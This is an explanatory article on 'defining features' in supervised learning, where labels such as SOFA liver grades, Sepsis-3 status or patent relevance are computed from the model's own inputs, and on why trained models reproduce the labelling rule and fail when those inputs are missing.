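# Defining features in supervised learning: when the inputs contain the measurements that define the label

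## What is a defining feature, and how does a label come to be computed from the inputs?

In supervised machine learning, a program learns from examples to predict one quantity from others. Each example pairs inputs (or features), such as a patient's age, heart rate and blood values, with a label, the answer the program should give, such as whether the patient has pneumonia. A learning algorithm fits a model to a training set of these pairs by adjusting the model's internal numbers until its predictions are close to the labels. Developers compare settings on a smaller development set, then measure the finished model on a test set of examples they kept out of the fitting. A high test score is the usual evidence that the model will work on new cases.

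A defining feature is an input that was also used to compute the label. Hagmann, Schamoni and Riezler (2023) introduced the term in *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* for a situation that arises easily in medical data. Suppose a hospital dataset lists, for each patient and hour, the blood concentration of bilirubin (a pigment that a failing liver does not clear) and a grade for liver failure. If the grade comes from comparing bilirubin with four thresholds, a model that receives bilirubin as an input needs no other input to get the grade right. It will learn the four thresholds and get a nearly perfect test score.

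### Observed labels and computed labels

Many labels are not computed. *Leveraging Implicit Expert Knowledge for Non-Circular Machine Learning in Sepsis Prediction* (Schamoni, Lindner and colleagues, 2019) mentions a model of pneumonia risk whose label is the patient's death. The hospital records a death when it happens, without applying a formula to the patient's blood values.

Other labels are indirect measurements. A fundamental measurement is a quantity that a person or an instrument records directly, like bilirubin, urine output or body weight. An indirect measurement is a value that a rule computes from fundamental ones. Body mass index, for example, is weight divided by the square of height. Nobody would train a model to predict body mass index from inputs that include height and weight, because the formula already gives the answer. When the label is a disease defined this way, the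 formula is longer and less familiar, and people do train models on inputs that include the measurements it uses.

Researchers have a decent reason to compute the label from the inputs. Sepsis, the main medical case here, is life-threatening organ failure that follows when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *The Third International Consensus Definitions for Sepsis and Septic Shock (Sepsis-3)* (Singer, Deutschman and colleagues, 2016) reports the work of a 19-member task force that revised the definition. It states that no gold standard test for sepsis exists and that no clinical measure captures the faulty response itself. Training a model to warn of sepsis requires knowing which patients had it and from what hour, but Schamoni and colleagues point out that hospitals do not routinely document the time of diagnosis or the stage of severity. There is also no reporting standard.

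The records do contain many measurements. MIMIC-II, a widely used intensive-care database, covers more than 16,000 adult patients. Singer and colleagues noted that automated systems can apply their organ-failure criterion retrospectively, using tests that hospitals often run anyway. Data curators therefore write the consensus definition as a program, run it over the records and store the output as the label. The German *S3 guideline on sepsis* (2025) reaffirmed the definition with full agreement.

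### The rules for liver, kidney and sepsis

The organ-failure criterion is the SOFA score (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment). It grades six systems (lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys) from 0 for normal to 4 for the worst, and adds the grades up to a total between 0 and 24. Experts chose the measurements and the cut-offs by consensus. The liver and kidney rules, in the form that Hagmann and colleagues use, are these:

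| Grade | Liver: bilirubin (mg/dl) | Kidney: creatinine (mg/dl) | Kidney: urine (ml per day) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | up to 1.2 | up to 1.2 | over 500 |
| 1 | over 1.2, up to 1.9 | over 1.2, up to 1.9 | – |
| 2 | over 1.9, up to 5.9 | over 1.9, up to 3.4 | – |
| 3 | over 5.9, up to 11.9 | over 3.4, up to 4.9 | over 200, up to 500 |
| 4 | over 11.9 | over 4.9 | up to 200 |

The liver grade depends on bilirubin and nothing else. (Singer and colleagues print the second and third ranges as 1.2–1.9 and 2.0–5.9, which leaves a reading of 1.95 without a grade. A program needs an answer for every value, and the version above has one.) The kidney grade takes two measurements. Creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood, gives one grade, urine output gives another, and the higher of the two counts:

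kidney SOFA = max(creatinine grade, urine grade)

A patient with creatinine at 1.5 and 450 ml of urine gets a 1 and a 3, and so a kidney grade of 3.

Sepsis-3 requires both a suspected infection and a SOFA criterion. Suspicion isn't measured directly, so curators infer it from what the doctors ordered. In *Assessment of Clinical Criteria for Sepsis*, the companion study to the definition, Seymour, Liu and colleagues (2016) looked for an antibiotic together with a culture, a sample of blood or another body fluid tested for microbes. If the antibiotic came first, the culture had to follow within 24 hours. If the culture came first, the doctors had to order the antibiotic within 72 hours. The study treated the earlier of the two events as the onset of infection and used organ scores from 48 hours before onset to 24 hours after.

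The SOFA criterion is officially a rise of at least 2 points. But Singer and colleagues let users assume a starting score of zero for any patient without known organ trouble, and then a rise of 2 and a total of 2 are the same thing. *Impact of different consensus definition criteria on sepsis diagnosis* documents how studies differ on this: some require a total of 2, others say they require a change of 2 but set the baseline to zero for everyone. Hagmann and colleagues use the highest total in the last 24 hours and write the whole rule as a product of two yes-or-no values:

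sepsis = (suspected infection) × (highest SOFA in 24 hours is 2 or more)

Gaps in the records force further choices. *Descriptors of Sepsis Using the Sepsis-3 Criteria*, a British cohort study, scored an organ as zero when its data were missing. *Spectral clustering of risk score trajectories stratifies sepsis patients by clinical outcome* had too few blood cultures and used diagnosis codes to identify infection instead. Two datasets with "Sepsis-3" labels can therefore have somewhat different labelling rules and defining features.

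### One patient, step by step

Take an invented patient in a surgical intensive care unit, with a full set of measurements on Monday at 08:00.

1. Her bilirubin is 2.4 mg/dl, which lies between 1.9 and 5.9. Liver grade: 2.
2. Her creatinine is 1.0 mg/dl and she passed 900 ml of urine in the past day. Both grades are 0, so the kidney grade is 0.
3. The other four systems are normal. The ratio of oxygen pressure in her arterial blood to the oxygen fraction in the air she breathes is 430 mm Hg, her platelet count is 210,000 per microlitre, her mean arterial pressure is 80 mm Hg without drugs to support it, and she is fully alert. Four more zeros. The total is 2, and with an assumed baseline of zero she meets the SOFA criterion.
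4. At 10:00 a nurse draws blood for a culture, and at 14:00 a doctor orders an antibiotic. The culture came first and the antibiotic followed within 72 hours, so the rule counts a suspected infection with its onset at 10:00. The measurements from 08:00 fall inside the window around that time.
5. One times one is one. The program writes "sepsis" into the label column.

Nobody asked her doctors whether she had sepsis. Their judgement affects the label only through the two orders. Without the blood culture, the label would be "no sepsis" even if every organ measurement were the same.

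The label also depends on the edition of the rule. *Development and Validation of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA)-2 Score* revised SOFA in 2025 with new thresholds and variables. According to ACDIS's *Reviewing SOFA-2*, a summary for clinical documentation specialists, liver grade 1 now extends to 3.0 mg/dl, so a bilirubin of 2.4 scores one point instead of two. If a curator put SOFA-2 into the same sepsis rule and the other five grades stayed at zero, the same measurements would give the patient a total of 1 instead of 2, and her label would flip.

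This happens to real patients too, at least at the level of the score. In *Patient-level reclassification and discordance between SOFA and SOFA-2*, Ono, Uchino and colleagues (2026) computed both scores for 134,528 admissions to Japanese intensive care units and found systematic shifts. The brain, circulation and lung scores shifted mostly upward, while the kidney scores shifted in both directions. In *Using the SOFA 2.0 score*, Lobo, Roepke and colleagues (2025) expect consequences for research that relies on Sepsis-3 and advise researchers to compute both scores during a transition period.

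### Which inputs count as defining

Now the same chart supplies the inputs. Write a patient's inputs as x₁, x₂, …, xₚ, and suppose that the labelling rule *l* uses the first *u* of them:

y = l(x₁, …, xᵤ), with u no larger than p

The defining features are x₁ to xᵤ. For the invented patient, they include bilirubin, creatinine, urine output, platelets and the other SOFA measurements, plus the times of the culture and the antibiotic. Her temperature and sodium level are ordinary inputs.

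Whether an input is defining depends only on the rule, not on how strongly the input correlates with the label. Two liver enzymes, ASAT and ALAT, were among the inputs that correlated most with the liver grade in the data of Hagmann and colleagues, but the rule does not use them. Bilirubin is a defining feature for the liver grade and, through the SOFA total, for Sepsis-3, but not for the kidney grade. A defining feature need not be a fundamental measurement. If a curator leaves a ready-made "suspected infection" column or the SOFA total among the inputs, the model receives the result of part of the rule.

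### The same arrangement in patent search

This also comes up outside medicine, in patent search. Before a patent office grants a patent, someone has to find the earlier patents that bear on whether the invention is new. A search model takes a new patent and an older one and predicts how relevant the older one is. Having people grade hundreds of thousands of such pairs would be expensive, so curators derive the grades from the citations that come with patents. *False perfection in machine prediction* (Hagmann and Riezler, 2021) describes the usual rule. An older patent gets a 3 if it belongs to the same family (the same invention, patented in another country), a 2 if a patent examiner cited it, a 1 if only the applicant did, and a 0 if nobody did. The paper uses 425,065 pairs that earlier researchers had graded this way.

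Only one of the conditions applies at a time. With a yes-or-no column for each type of citation, the rule therefore shrinks to a sum:

relevance = 1 × (applicant citation) + 2 × (examiner citation) + 3 × (same family)

If those three columns are among the inputs, next to scores for how similar the two texts are, a model can add them up without using the texts. Something similar happened in a public competition, CLEF-IP 2010, when one team, Magdy and Jones, extracted the applicant's own citations from each query patent and added them to its search results. Applicants and examiners often cite the same patents, so the added results partly overlapped with the correct answers, and other researchers later questioned whether the evaluation was valid. Hagmann and Riezler treat such cases, where the inputs contain only some of the defining features, as a weaker form of the problem.

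### Who would notice?

The problem is obvious in the sum above but harder to see in practice, because different people often write the rule and train the model. Hagmann and Riezler describe how a data curator collects the records, computes the labels and publishes the dataset with a fixed split into training, development and test sets. Machine learning practitioners then download it and compete for the best test score. This has helped the field by making results comparable, but it also means practitioners don't have to ask how the data were produced. The table they download has several dozen columns of measurements and one of labels, and nothing in it shows that a formula produced the labels. It is normal good practice to keep every column that raises the score, and the defining features raise it the most.

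Ignorance of the labeling rule cannot be the whole explanation, because the Sepsis-3 rule is public and some teams have both computed the labels and chosen the inputs. Schamoni and colleagues cite a 2018 sepsis model by Nemati and co-workers, who computed their labels from SOFA and also gave the model the measurements needed to detect a change in SOFA. Hagmann and Riezler write that defining features can get into a model deliberately or inadvertently.

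### From "circular" to "defining"

The idea is recent, and nearly all the work on it comes from one research group at Heidelberg University. Schamoni and colleagues, a team of computational linguists and intensive-care physicians, raised it in 2019 as an objection to how others had built sepsis models. They called the practice circular, a term from the philosophy of science. Two years later, Hagmann and Riezler extended the objection to machine learning in general, added the patent case and a statistical test, and named these inputs "circular features". Their lecture slides, *Validity*, keep that name and equate a circular feature with a fundamental measurement that defines the label.

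In a 2023 paper that grew out of a chapter in a 2021 book by Riezler and Hagmann, Hagmann and colleagues switched to the term "defining features" and extended the experiments from single organ scores to the full Sepsis-3 rule. They write that the literature had not discussed the problem before, which is true only if one leaves out the group's own earlier work. The newer term is better because it points to the connection between the feature and the label. Bilirubin is not circular in itself, and giving it to a model is a problem only when somebody computed the label from it.

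## Why does the model learn the definition and nothing else?

If a model has bilirubin among its inputs, the other columns cannot improve its prediction of the liver grade, whatever the learning algorithm, because of how the curator made the label. In practice, trained models mostly ignore the other columns, with some exceptions.

### The label is independent of everything else

Write the label again as y = l(x₁, …, xᵤ), and let xᵤ₊₁ to xₚ be the inputs that the rule does not use. Once the defining features have fixed values, the rule gives a single value of y, whatever the other inputs are:

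P(y | x₁, …, xₚ) = P(y | x₁, …, xᵤ) = 1 if y = l(x₁, …, xᵤ), and 0 otherwise

Given the defining features, the label y is conditionally independent of the other inputs. Those inputs can still correlate strongly with y across all patients. But patients with the same bilirubin all have the same liver grade, so within such a group the other inputs have no variation in grade to explain.

The machine learning textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines the risk of a predictor as its expected loss over the population, where the loss is a number for how bad each wrong prediction is. For yes-or-no labels, it shows that the risk can be minimised separately at every possible input x, and that the best prediction at x depends only on the loss and on the probabilities P(Y | X = x). With a computed label, those probabilities depend only on the defining features. The labelling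 rule is therefore the best possible predictor. It makes no errors, so a predictor that also uses other inputs can at best match it.

However, many functions get every label right on a finite training set, and some of them use the other inputs. Using those inputs cannot lower the error below what the rule achieves, but a learning algorithm may still use them.

### Ten patients

Suppose ten invented patients each have a yes-or-no label, "liver grade of 2 or more", which the curator computes by checking whether bilirubin is above 1.9 mg/dl. The model receives bilirubin and ALAT, a liver enzyme that the rule does not use.

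| Patient | Bilirubin (mg/dl) | ALAT (units per litre) | Label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 22 | no |
| B | 0.7 | 31 | no |
| C | 0.9 | 95 | no |
| D | 1.1 | 18 | no |
| E | 1.4 | 40 | no |
| F | 1.8 | 52 | no |
| G | 2.3 | 35 | yes |
| H | 3.1 | 120 | yes |
| I | 6.4 | 210 | yes |
| J | 12.5 | 88 | yes |

Entropy measures uncertainty in bits, from 0 for a certain answer to 1 for a fair coin toss. With four positives in ten, the entropy of the label is

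−0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 0.6 log₂ 0.6 = 0.971 bits

Cutting ALAT at 60 puts four patients above the cut, three of them positive, and six below, one of them positive. The entropy is 0.811 bits in the upper group and 0.650 in the lower. The weighted average is 0.4 × 0.811 + 0.6 × 0.650 = 0.715, so knowing which side of the cut a patient falls on gains 0.971 − 0.715 = 0.256 bits. A model that used only this cut would predict fairly well, getting eight of the ten patients right and getting C and G wrong.

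A cut on bilirubin at 1.9 leaves four positives on one side and six negatives on the other. The remaining entropy is zero, and the gain is the full 0.971 bits. A second split on ALAT would divide the four high-bilirubin patients into three with high ALAT and one with low ALAT, but all four are positive. The other six are negative whatever their ALAT, so the gain from ALAT after bilirubin is zero.

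Some learning algorithms do this calculation explicitly. A decision tree algorithm that picks the split with the largest gain would split on bilirubin and then stop, because both branches would be pure. ALAT would not appear in the tree. Its 0.256 bits of information about the label are all contained in bilirubin's 0.971 bits, so ALAT helps only when bilirubin is absent.

### Why testing does not reveal it

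The test error of a model f is the share of test patients for whom f(x) differs from the label. If the curator labelled the test set with the same rule l, and f has reproduced that rule, then f(x) = l(x) for every patient and the error is zero, regardless of the size of the test set. A larger test set gives a more precise estimate of how well the model agrees with the rule, but that agreement is already known.

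In practice the scores fall slightly short of perfect. Hagmann and colleagues trained a neural network to predict the liver grade from 43 clinical inputs, including bilirubin. It reached 99.7% accuracy on its 323,404 training points, which came from 620 patients in a surgical intensive care unit in Mannheim, and 97% on 80,671 test points. They took the narrow gap between the two figures as a reason to investigate, although most developers would welcome it, since a narrow gap usually means that a model has not just memorised its training data.

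The usual next step is external validation, a test on patients from another hospital. This works well for detecting shortcuts, inputs that correlate with the label in the training data but not elsewhere, because a model that relies on one loses accuracy when the correlation changes. With a defining feature, the new patients may be older or sicker, which changes the distribution of the inputs, P(x), but P(y | x) stays the same because the curator there uses the same formula. A model that has reproduced the formula will score just as well on the new patients, provided that the hospital recorded the measurements.

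*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) makes the same conditional-independence argument about predicting hair colour from photographs of celebrities, a case where developers want the model to rely on one input. The paper calls the hair in the picture a "perfect stable feature" because it determines the label in every dataset, so a model that relies on it alone will work everywhere. Bilirubin is also a perfect stable feature for the liver grade. Researchers who work on shortcuts look for inputs whose relation to the label never changes, so their tests would not flag a model that relies on bilirubin.

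Schamoni and colleagues point out that there is no independent ground truth against which to test the predictions. A second hospital supplies one only if its labels come from a source other than the definition, such as doctors' diagnoses.

Same-rule validation can still catch a model that has learned only part of the rule. In the Mannheim data, for example, the patients were very sick, and only 522 of the 28,122 observations with an infection had a SOFA total below the Sepsis-3 cut-off of 2. A model could ignore the SOFA criterion, predict sepsis whenever an infection is suspected, and be right for 98% of these observations. That model would give many false alarms on a ward where many infected patients have healthy organs, and testing it there would reveal them. The obvious fix would be to train on data from both wards, and the model would then learn the rest of the rule.

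### What gradient training does

Most neural networks learn by gradient descent, which changes the network's weights in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss on the training examples. Gradient descent doesn't compute information gain, but there is a fairly good explanation of why networks trained this way tend to learn the same rule as the decision tree.

With the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, a training example's effect on the weights is proportional to 1/(1 + eᵐ), where the margin m measures how confidently the network already gets that example right. This factor is 0.5 at m = 0, where the network gives both labels equal probability, and about 0.007 at m = 5. If the network learns to use bilirubin early, patients I and J soon have large margins and contribute little to further training, so the correlation between their ALAT and their label also has little effect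 on the weights.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect "gradient starvation". The researchers brightened all the dog pictures in a training set, darkened all the cat pictures, trained a network on them, and then tested it on unaltered pictures. The network had learned to rely on brightness at the expense of other features. In *Gradient Starvation*, Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) proved that, in a simplified, linearised network with two features, making one feature stronger reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. They also trained a small network on points in a plane. When they shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal position. Longer training, a different optimiser and the standard regularisation methods did not change this.

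Pezeshki and colleagues add that starvation can be useful. If the training and test data share the same dominant feature, ignoring the weaker ones protects against overfitting. When one rule has labelled all the data, this condition always holds, so starvation can only look beneficial.

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which every input predicts the label perfectly on its own, but some inputs need a more complicated decision boundary. One threshold on the simple input separates the two classes, while along each complex input the classes alternate in five or seven bands. The networks used only the simple input. In a dataset with one simple input and 249 complex ones, the network's ranking of the examples stayed perfect when the researchers scrambled all the complex inputs, but fell to chance when they scrambled the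 simple one. Networks trained without the simple input learned the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy, so the complex inputs were not too difficult to learn.

They found the same with pictures. Each image had a handwritten digit in one half and a vehicle in the other, always a 0 with a car or a 1 with a truck. Four standard image networks relied on the digit alone, although one of them could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it had only the vehicles. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) examined networks trained on images where colour and shape each revealed the label. Colour could be read almost perfectly from the networks' internal values, but shape was less readable than in an untrained network. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) gives a theoretical account of such forgetting in small networks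 when simple features are enough to classify the whole training set.

These results are more relevant to clinical data than one might expect, because the networks ignored inputs that predicted the label perfectly, whereas predictions from ALAT are wrong for two patients in ten. A threshold on bilirubin is also about as simple as a decision boundary can be. However, *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way to find networks that use the vehicle half of the same kind of images. Networks can therefore use the inputs they ignored here, though standard training usually doesn't lead them to.

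### Simple but imperfect inputs can win

The defining features have an advantage because they are sufficient to determine the label, but gradient training also favours inputs that are easy to use, even when other inputs are more predictive. In another dataset that Shah and colleagues built, the simple input predicted the label only 95% of the time, while the complex inputs predicted it perfectly. The networks still used the simple input and stayed at about 95% accuracy.

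*On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes an input's predictivity, how reliably it indicates the label, from its availability, how easily a network can extract it. In one experiment, one input was 90% predictive and the other was 85% predictive but 64 times larger in scale. Networks relied too heavily on the larger input, and deeper networks did so more. Linear models showed relatively little of this bias. Copying an input into several columns also makes it more available, which may matter for clinical tables, since they often include the latest value, daily mean and daily maximum of the same measurement. Neither input determined the label in these experiments, so they do not show that a network would favor a more available input over an exact and simple rule. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) offers a related mathematical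 account, in which the features a network learns fastest also keep more influence after training has converged.

The amount of data matters too. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The total length is

bits to describe the model + N × extra bits per example

where N is the number of training examples and the extra bits are the price of the model's imperfect predictions. A simple, imperfect model wins when N is small. A complex, accurate one takes over at the point where

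N = (difference in model bits) / (difference in extra bits per example)

Experiments tested this on coloured handwritten digits with a watermark, varying how complex and how predictive each cue was. The points at which trained networks switched from one cue to another correlated at 0.976 with the predicted points.

For the ten patients, one threshold on bilirubin takes about as many bits to describe as one threshold on ALAT. The ALAT model needs another 0.715 bits for every patient and the bilirubin model needs none, so the formula gives the bilirubin model the lower total more or less from the start. A longer rule needs more data to reach a lower total than a proxy feature (an input outside the rule that carries much of the same information). If the full rule took 200 more bits to describe than the proxy, and the proxy again left 0.715 bits per patient, the full rule would have the lower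 total after about 280 patients, far fewer than many intensive-care datasets contain.

Networks can fail to learn a very complicated rule. In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) used labels that depend on whether a hidden selection of bits contains an odd or even number of ones, a rule known to be hard for networks to learn. He gave the networks one input that determined the label perfectly through this rule and five easy inputs that agreed with the label 60% of the time. With 8,000 examples, both plain feed-forward networks and transformers fitted the data but generally failed to use the perfect input when it was ten or more bits long. With an unlimited supply of fresh examples, the feed-forward networks improved, but the transformers often got worse. The organ scores are much simpler, because they consist of a few thresholds and the grade never falls as bilirubin rises.

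### When other inputs keep some weight

Hagmann and colleagues write that models trained on such data "learn nothing else" but the definition. This is a good approximation when the dataset is large, the measurements are complete, and the model is flexible, but it is too strong in several other situations.

In a small sample, an irrelevant input can match the label by luck. With ten patients and four positives, a random column has a 2 in 210 chance of separating the two groups perfectly with a single cut. Among 42 independent random columns, the chance that at least one does so is about one in three. The algorithm then cannot distinguish that column from bilirubin. With twenty patients and eight positives, the chance that at least one of the 42 columns separates the groups is below 0.1%.

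Penalties on large weights are another exception. Developers often add a ridge penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, to keep a model from overfitting. Take two inputs on the same scale with correlation r, and a numerical label that equals the first input exactly. Without a penalty, linear regression gives them weights of 1 and 0. With it, the weights are

w₁ = (1 + λ − r²) / ((1 + λ)² − r²)  and  w₂ = λr / ((1 + λ)² − r²)

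For r = 0.8 and λ = 0.1, the weights are 0.81 and 0.14. The second input now affects the prediction although it adds no information, because the penalty is smaller for two moderate weights than for one large one. It is still a weak fallback, since the same input would get a weight of 0.8 if it were the only input and there were no penalty. A lasso penalty, which uses the absolute size of the weights instead of their squares, leaves the second weight at exactly zero in this example.

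Gradient descent tends to find small weights even without an explicit penalty on large ones, and Puli and colleagues show that this can make a model rely on an imperfect input when a perfect one is available. They trained a linear model on 1,000 examples with 300 inputs. One input was equal to the label. Another agreed with the label only 90% of the time, but its values were ten times larger, so a weight of 0.1 on it had as much effect as a weight of 1 on the perfect input. The remaining 298 were noise. The model relied on the large input and used the noise to memorise the exceptions, so it got every training example right. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the perfect input still matched the label but the large input agreed with it only 10% of the time.

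Whether this could happen with bilirubin depends partly on the scale of the inputs. In the ten-patient table, ALAT goes up to 210 and bilirubin only to 12.5, so using the raw numbers gives ALAT an advantage. Rescaling all inputs to the same spread, as Hagmann and colleagues did, removes that advantage. The proof by Puli and colleagues also requires many inputs compared with the number of exceptions the model must memorise. That is plausible for a few hundred patients with thousands of columns each, but much less so for 43 columns and 300,000 rows.

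Some models cannot express the rule. For example, a model that adds up one curve per input cannot represent the maximum in the kidney rule. If it gives 3 when only creatinine is at grade 3 and 3 when only urine is, it must give 6 when both are, but the right answer is 3. The best additive model in the Mannheim data reached a data fit of 95%, so other inputs could in principle have improved it, but they contributed nothing to that model. Models whose output can only change gradually have a similar difficulty near a threshold. They give patients with a bilirubin of 1.8 and 2.0 almost the same score, and another input might help to separate them.

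Finally, the argument depends on the model receiving the same values that the rule used. If the curator computed the label from exact laboratory results and the model receives rounded or outdated ones, some uncertainty about the label remains, and ALAT can reduce it. The same is true of training rows in which bilirubin is blank but the label comes from a more complete record. But if the curator scored organs with missing measurements as zero, the blank determines the grade, and the other inputs add nothing in the incomplete rows, just as in the complete ones.

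## What happens when the defining measurements are missing?

A model can get the liver grade right from bilirubin alone, as long as the laboratory measures it. Hagmann and colleagues predicted that such models "will fail catastrophically" on patients whose defining measurements are missing. Two experiments from the Heidelberg group tested this by ablation, removing or blanking an input to see how much a model depends on it. The patent experiment supports the prediction well. The liver experiment is harder to interpret, because its accuracy figures match those of a program that uses no patient data.

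### The Mannheim data

The liver data come from a 22-bed surgical intensive care unit at the University Medical Centre Mannheim. *Ground truth labels challenge the validity of sepsis consensus definitions* (Lindner, Schamoni and colleagues, 2022) describes the unit's electronic record system, which holds monitoring data, staff documentation and laboratory reports. The 620 patients in the liver experiment contributed about 650 measurement points each, and a fifth of the points (80,671) formed the test set. Each point has 43 inputs: the patient's age and 42 clinical values, such as heart rate, temperature, bilirubin and creatinine.

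Many of these values do not exist at the start of a stay. Schamoni, Hagmann and Riezler (2022), in *Ensembling Neural Networks for Improved Prediction and Privacy*, explain how they prepared records from this unit. They divided each stay into half-hour steps and filled the early gaps with standard values that a clinical expert had chosen. After the first real measurement, each value stood until a new one replaced it. They then standardised every input by subtracting its mean μ and dividing by its standard deviation σ:

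z = (x − μ) / σ

The finished table has no missing values. It has a bilirubin value for every half hour, even before the first blood test, and none of the 43 inputs indicates which values came from a laboratory. After standardisation, a value of 0 means average.

### Blanking bilirubin

Hagmann and colleagues took the network that had scored 97% on the test points and set its bilirubin input to 0, the average, at every point. They left the other 42 inputs unchanged. The network then predicted a liver grade of 0 for 99.7% of the points, and its accuracy fell to 76.3%. A second network that they trained without bilirubin reached 76%.

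But about 76% of the true grades are 0, so a program that always answers 0 would be just as accurate as either network. Accuracy alone is therefore weak evidence of what the networks had learned.

The first network gave a grade of 0 at 99.7% of the test points. It gave a higher grade at only about 240 points, while about 19,000 had a true grade of 1 or more. Even if all 240 of those grades were right, the network found little more than 1% of the points with any liver trouble. It still had the platelets, the liver enzymes and about 39 other inputs, but its grades made practically no use of them.

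The second network's output did vary with the patient. Hagmann and colleagues fitted a simple additive model to its predictions, and inputs other than bilirubin explained 34% of the variation. A network can vary its answers and still be no more accurate than one that always answers 0. Suppose that 760 of 1,000 invented points have a true grade of 0, so always answering 0 is right 76% of the time. A network that wrongly raises 100 of these, but correctly grades 100 of the other 240, also gets 660 + 100 = 760 right, and it finds many of the sick patients. The second network's underlying score may instead rise for sicker patients but seldom get high enough to round up to 1.

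Without bilirubin, an additive model explained 26% of the variation in the true grades from four other inputs (two liver enzymes, a clotting test and the platelet count), against 100% with bilirubin. Those four inputs therefore contained some information about the grades, but not much.

This matters for the claim of catastrophic failure, because the drop from 97% to 76% combines two losses. Part of the drop comes from losing information that only bilirubin carries, which no model could recover. The rest comes from information in the remaining inputs that the network never learned to use, and only this second loss is a fault of the training. The difference in accuracy between the blanked network and the network trained without bilirubin measures the second loss, and it is about zero. The experiment thus shows that the first network had no fallback, but not that a good fallback was available.

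Other measures would show whether the network trained with bilirubin failed to learn something useful from the other inputs. Balanced accuracy averages the share of correct answers within each of the five grades, so always answering 0 earns only 20%. Sensitivity is the share of patients with a failing liver that the model finds, and always answering 0 would give a sensitivity of 0%. The AUROC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, and here it could be calculated from the networks' scores before rounding. If the AUROC for grades of 2 or more were 0.80 for the network trained without bilirubin, but 0.50, which is chance, for the one trained with bilirubin and tested with it blanked, then training with bilirubin would have kept that network from learning to use the other inputs. If both were near 0.50, there would have been little to learn from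 those inputs.

### Blanking the citations

The patent experiment has better inputs to fall back on and a more informative measure. Hagmann and Riezler used 2,000 Japanese patents as queries and searched for relevant patents in English. They trained a seven-layer network on 1,500 of the queries (318,375 query-document pairs) and tested it on the other 500 (106,690 pairs). The network received five inputs: the three citation columns that define relevance, a score for word overlap between the two texts, and a similarity score from another neural network. They simplified the label to yes or no, counting any of the three types of citation as "relevant".

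They report F1, which combines precision (the share of the patents called relevant that really are) with recall (the share of relevant patents that the model finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Correctly rejecting irrelevant patents does not raise F1, and a model that finds no relevant ones scores 0%.

| | Liver grade, accuracy | Patents, F1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All inputs | 97% | 100% |
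| Defining features blanked at test time | 76.3% | 0% |
| Trained without them | 76% | 75.9% |
| Constant answer | about 76% (always 0) | 0% (always "irrelevant") |

The two figures near 76% in the third row are unrelated. In the liver column, always giving the same answer scores 76%. In the patent column, 75.9% is probably a good result, but that depends on how many of the pairs are relevant, and the paper is inconsistent about this. The dataset has 425,065 pairs. If 200 per query are irrelevant, only 12 or 13 per query are relevant, or about 6% of all pairs, and calling every pair relevant would give an F1 of 11%. However, the paper also describes about 250 relevant and 200 irrelevant documents per query, which would make 900,000 pairs. Calling every pair relevant would then give an F1 of 71%, and 75.9% would be unimpressive. The totals are more credible than this description because the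 training and test counts add up to them exactly.

So the two text scores were a good substitute for the citations, and a network of the same kind could learn to use them. The network that also had citations did not learn to use the scores, and it found no relevant patents when the citations were missing. The liver experiment lacks this evidence. The choice of measure also matters a lot, because a network that rejects every pair has an F1 of 0% but an accuracy of about 94%.

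The blanking gave the network false inputs, because a 0 in a citation column means that there is no such citation, not that the value is unknown. The rule makes a patent without any citation irrelevant, so the network applied it correctly to those inputs. One might call this unfair, but a new patent application would produce much the same inputs. Examiner citations exist only after the examiner has searched, so a program that helps with the search would get a 0 in that column for every pair.

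### When only part of the rule is among the inputs

Hagmann and Riezler also trained networks on the text scores plus some of the citation columns. Adding only the applicant's citations gave an F1 of 83%, about seven points higher than with the texts alone. Adding both the applicant's and the examiner's citations raised it to nearly 100%, although the network had no column for patents in the same family. A likely reason is that family members describe the same invention, so their texts are similar enough for the network to identify them from the text scores.

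The text scores lost influence as more of the rule became available. Both still contributed strongly when the network had only the applicant's citations alongside them. Once it also had the examiner's citations, the neural similarity score contributed nothing and word overlap contributed less. A curator who deletes some of the defining columns from a clinical table may therefore still end up with a model that relies heavily on the others. Blanking the citations that these two networks still receive would show how heavily each network relies on them.

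### Why measurements go missing

In hospital records, a measurement is often missing for some patients but not others. *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025) distinguishes results that went missing for unknown reasons from tests that nobody thought necessary. Missing bilirubin values mostly belong to the second group. According to *The Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA) Score*, bilirubin is the variable most often missing from the score, usually because the clinician assumes that it is normal. *Predictive validity of daily sequential organ failure assessment (SOFA)-2 score* (Helleberg, Sundelin and colleagues, 2026) examined 29,820 admissions to Swedish intensive care units. On the first day, 27.7% lacked data for the liver grade and 14.2% for the clotting grade, while the lung and kidney data were more than 99% complete.

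Hospitals differ in how complete their measurements are. Kuzukıran Kocataş (2026) points out in *SOFA-2 reclassification* that 30.2% of the Japanese admissions studied by Ono and colleagues lacked all the variables for the lung grade in one of the two versions of the score.

Doctors also order tests when they suspect a problem. *Preserving Informative Presence* (Sim, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) covers 6,039 admissions to general wards in South Korea. Lactate, a blood value that often rises in severe illness, was missing for over 80% of the patients who stayed stable and for 7% of those who later deteriorated.

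Results also take time. In *Who Gets Re-ranked When a Clinical Model Gains New Data?*, Siddappa, Raju and colleagues (2026) found that three hours after the patient arrived, 83% of emergency department visits at one hospital and 67% at another had laboratory results. For the rest, nobody had ordered the tests or the results were not back.

### How a filled gap becomes a diagnosis

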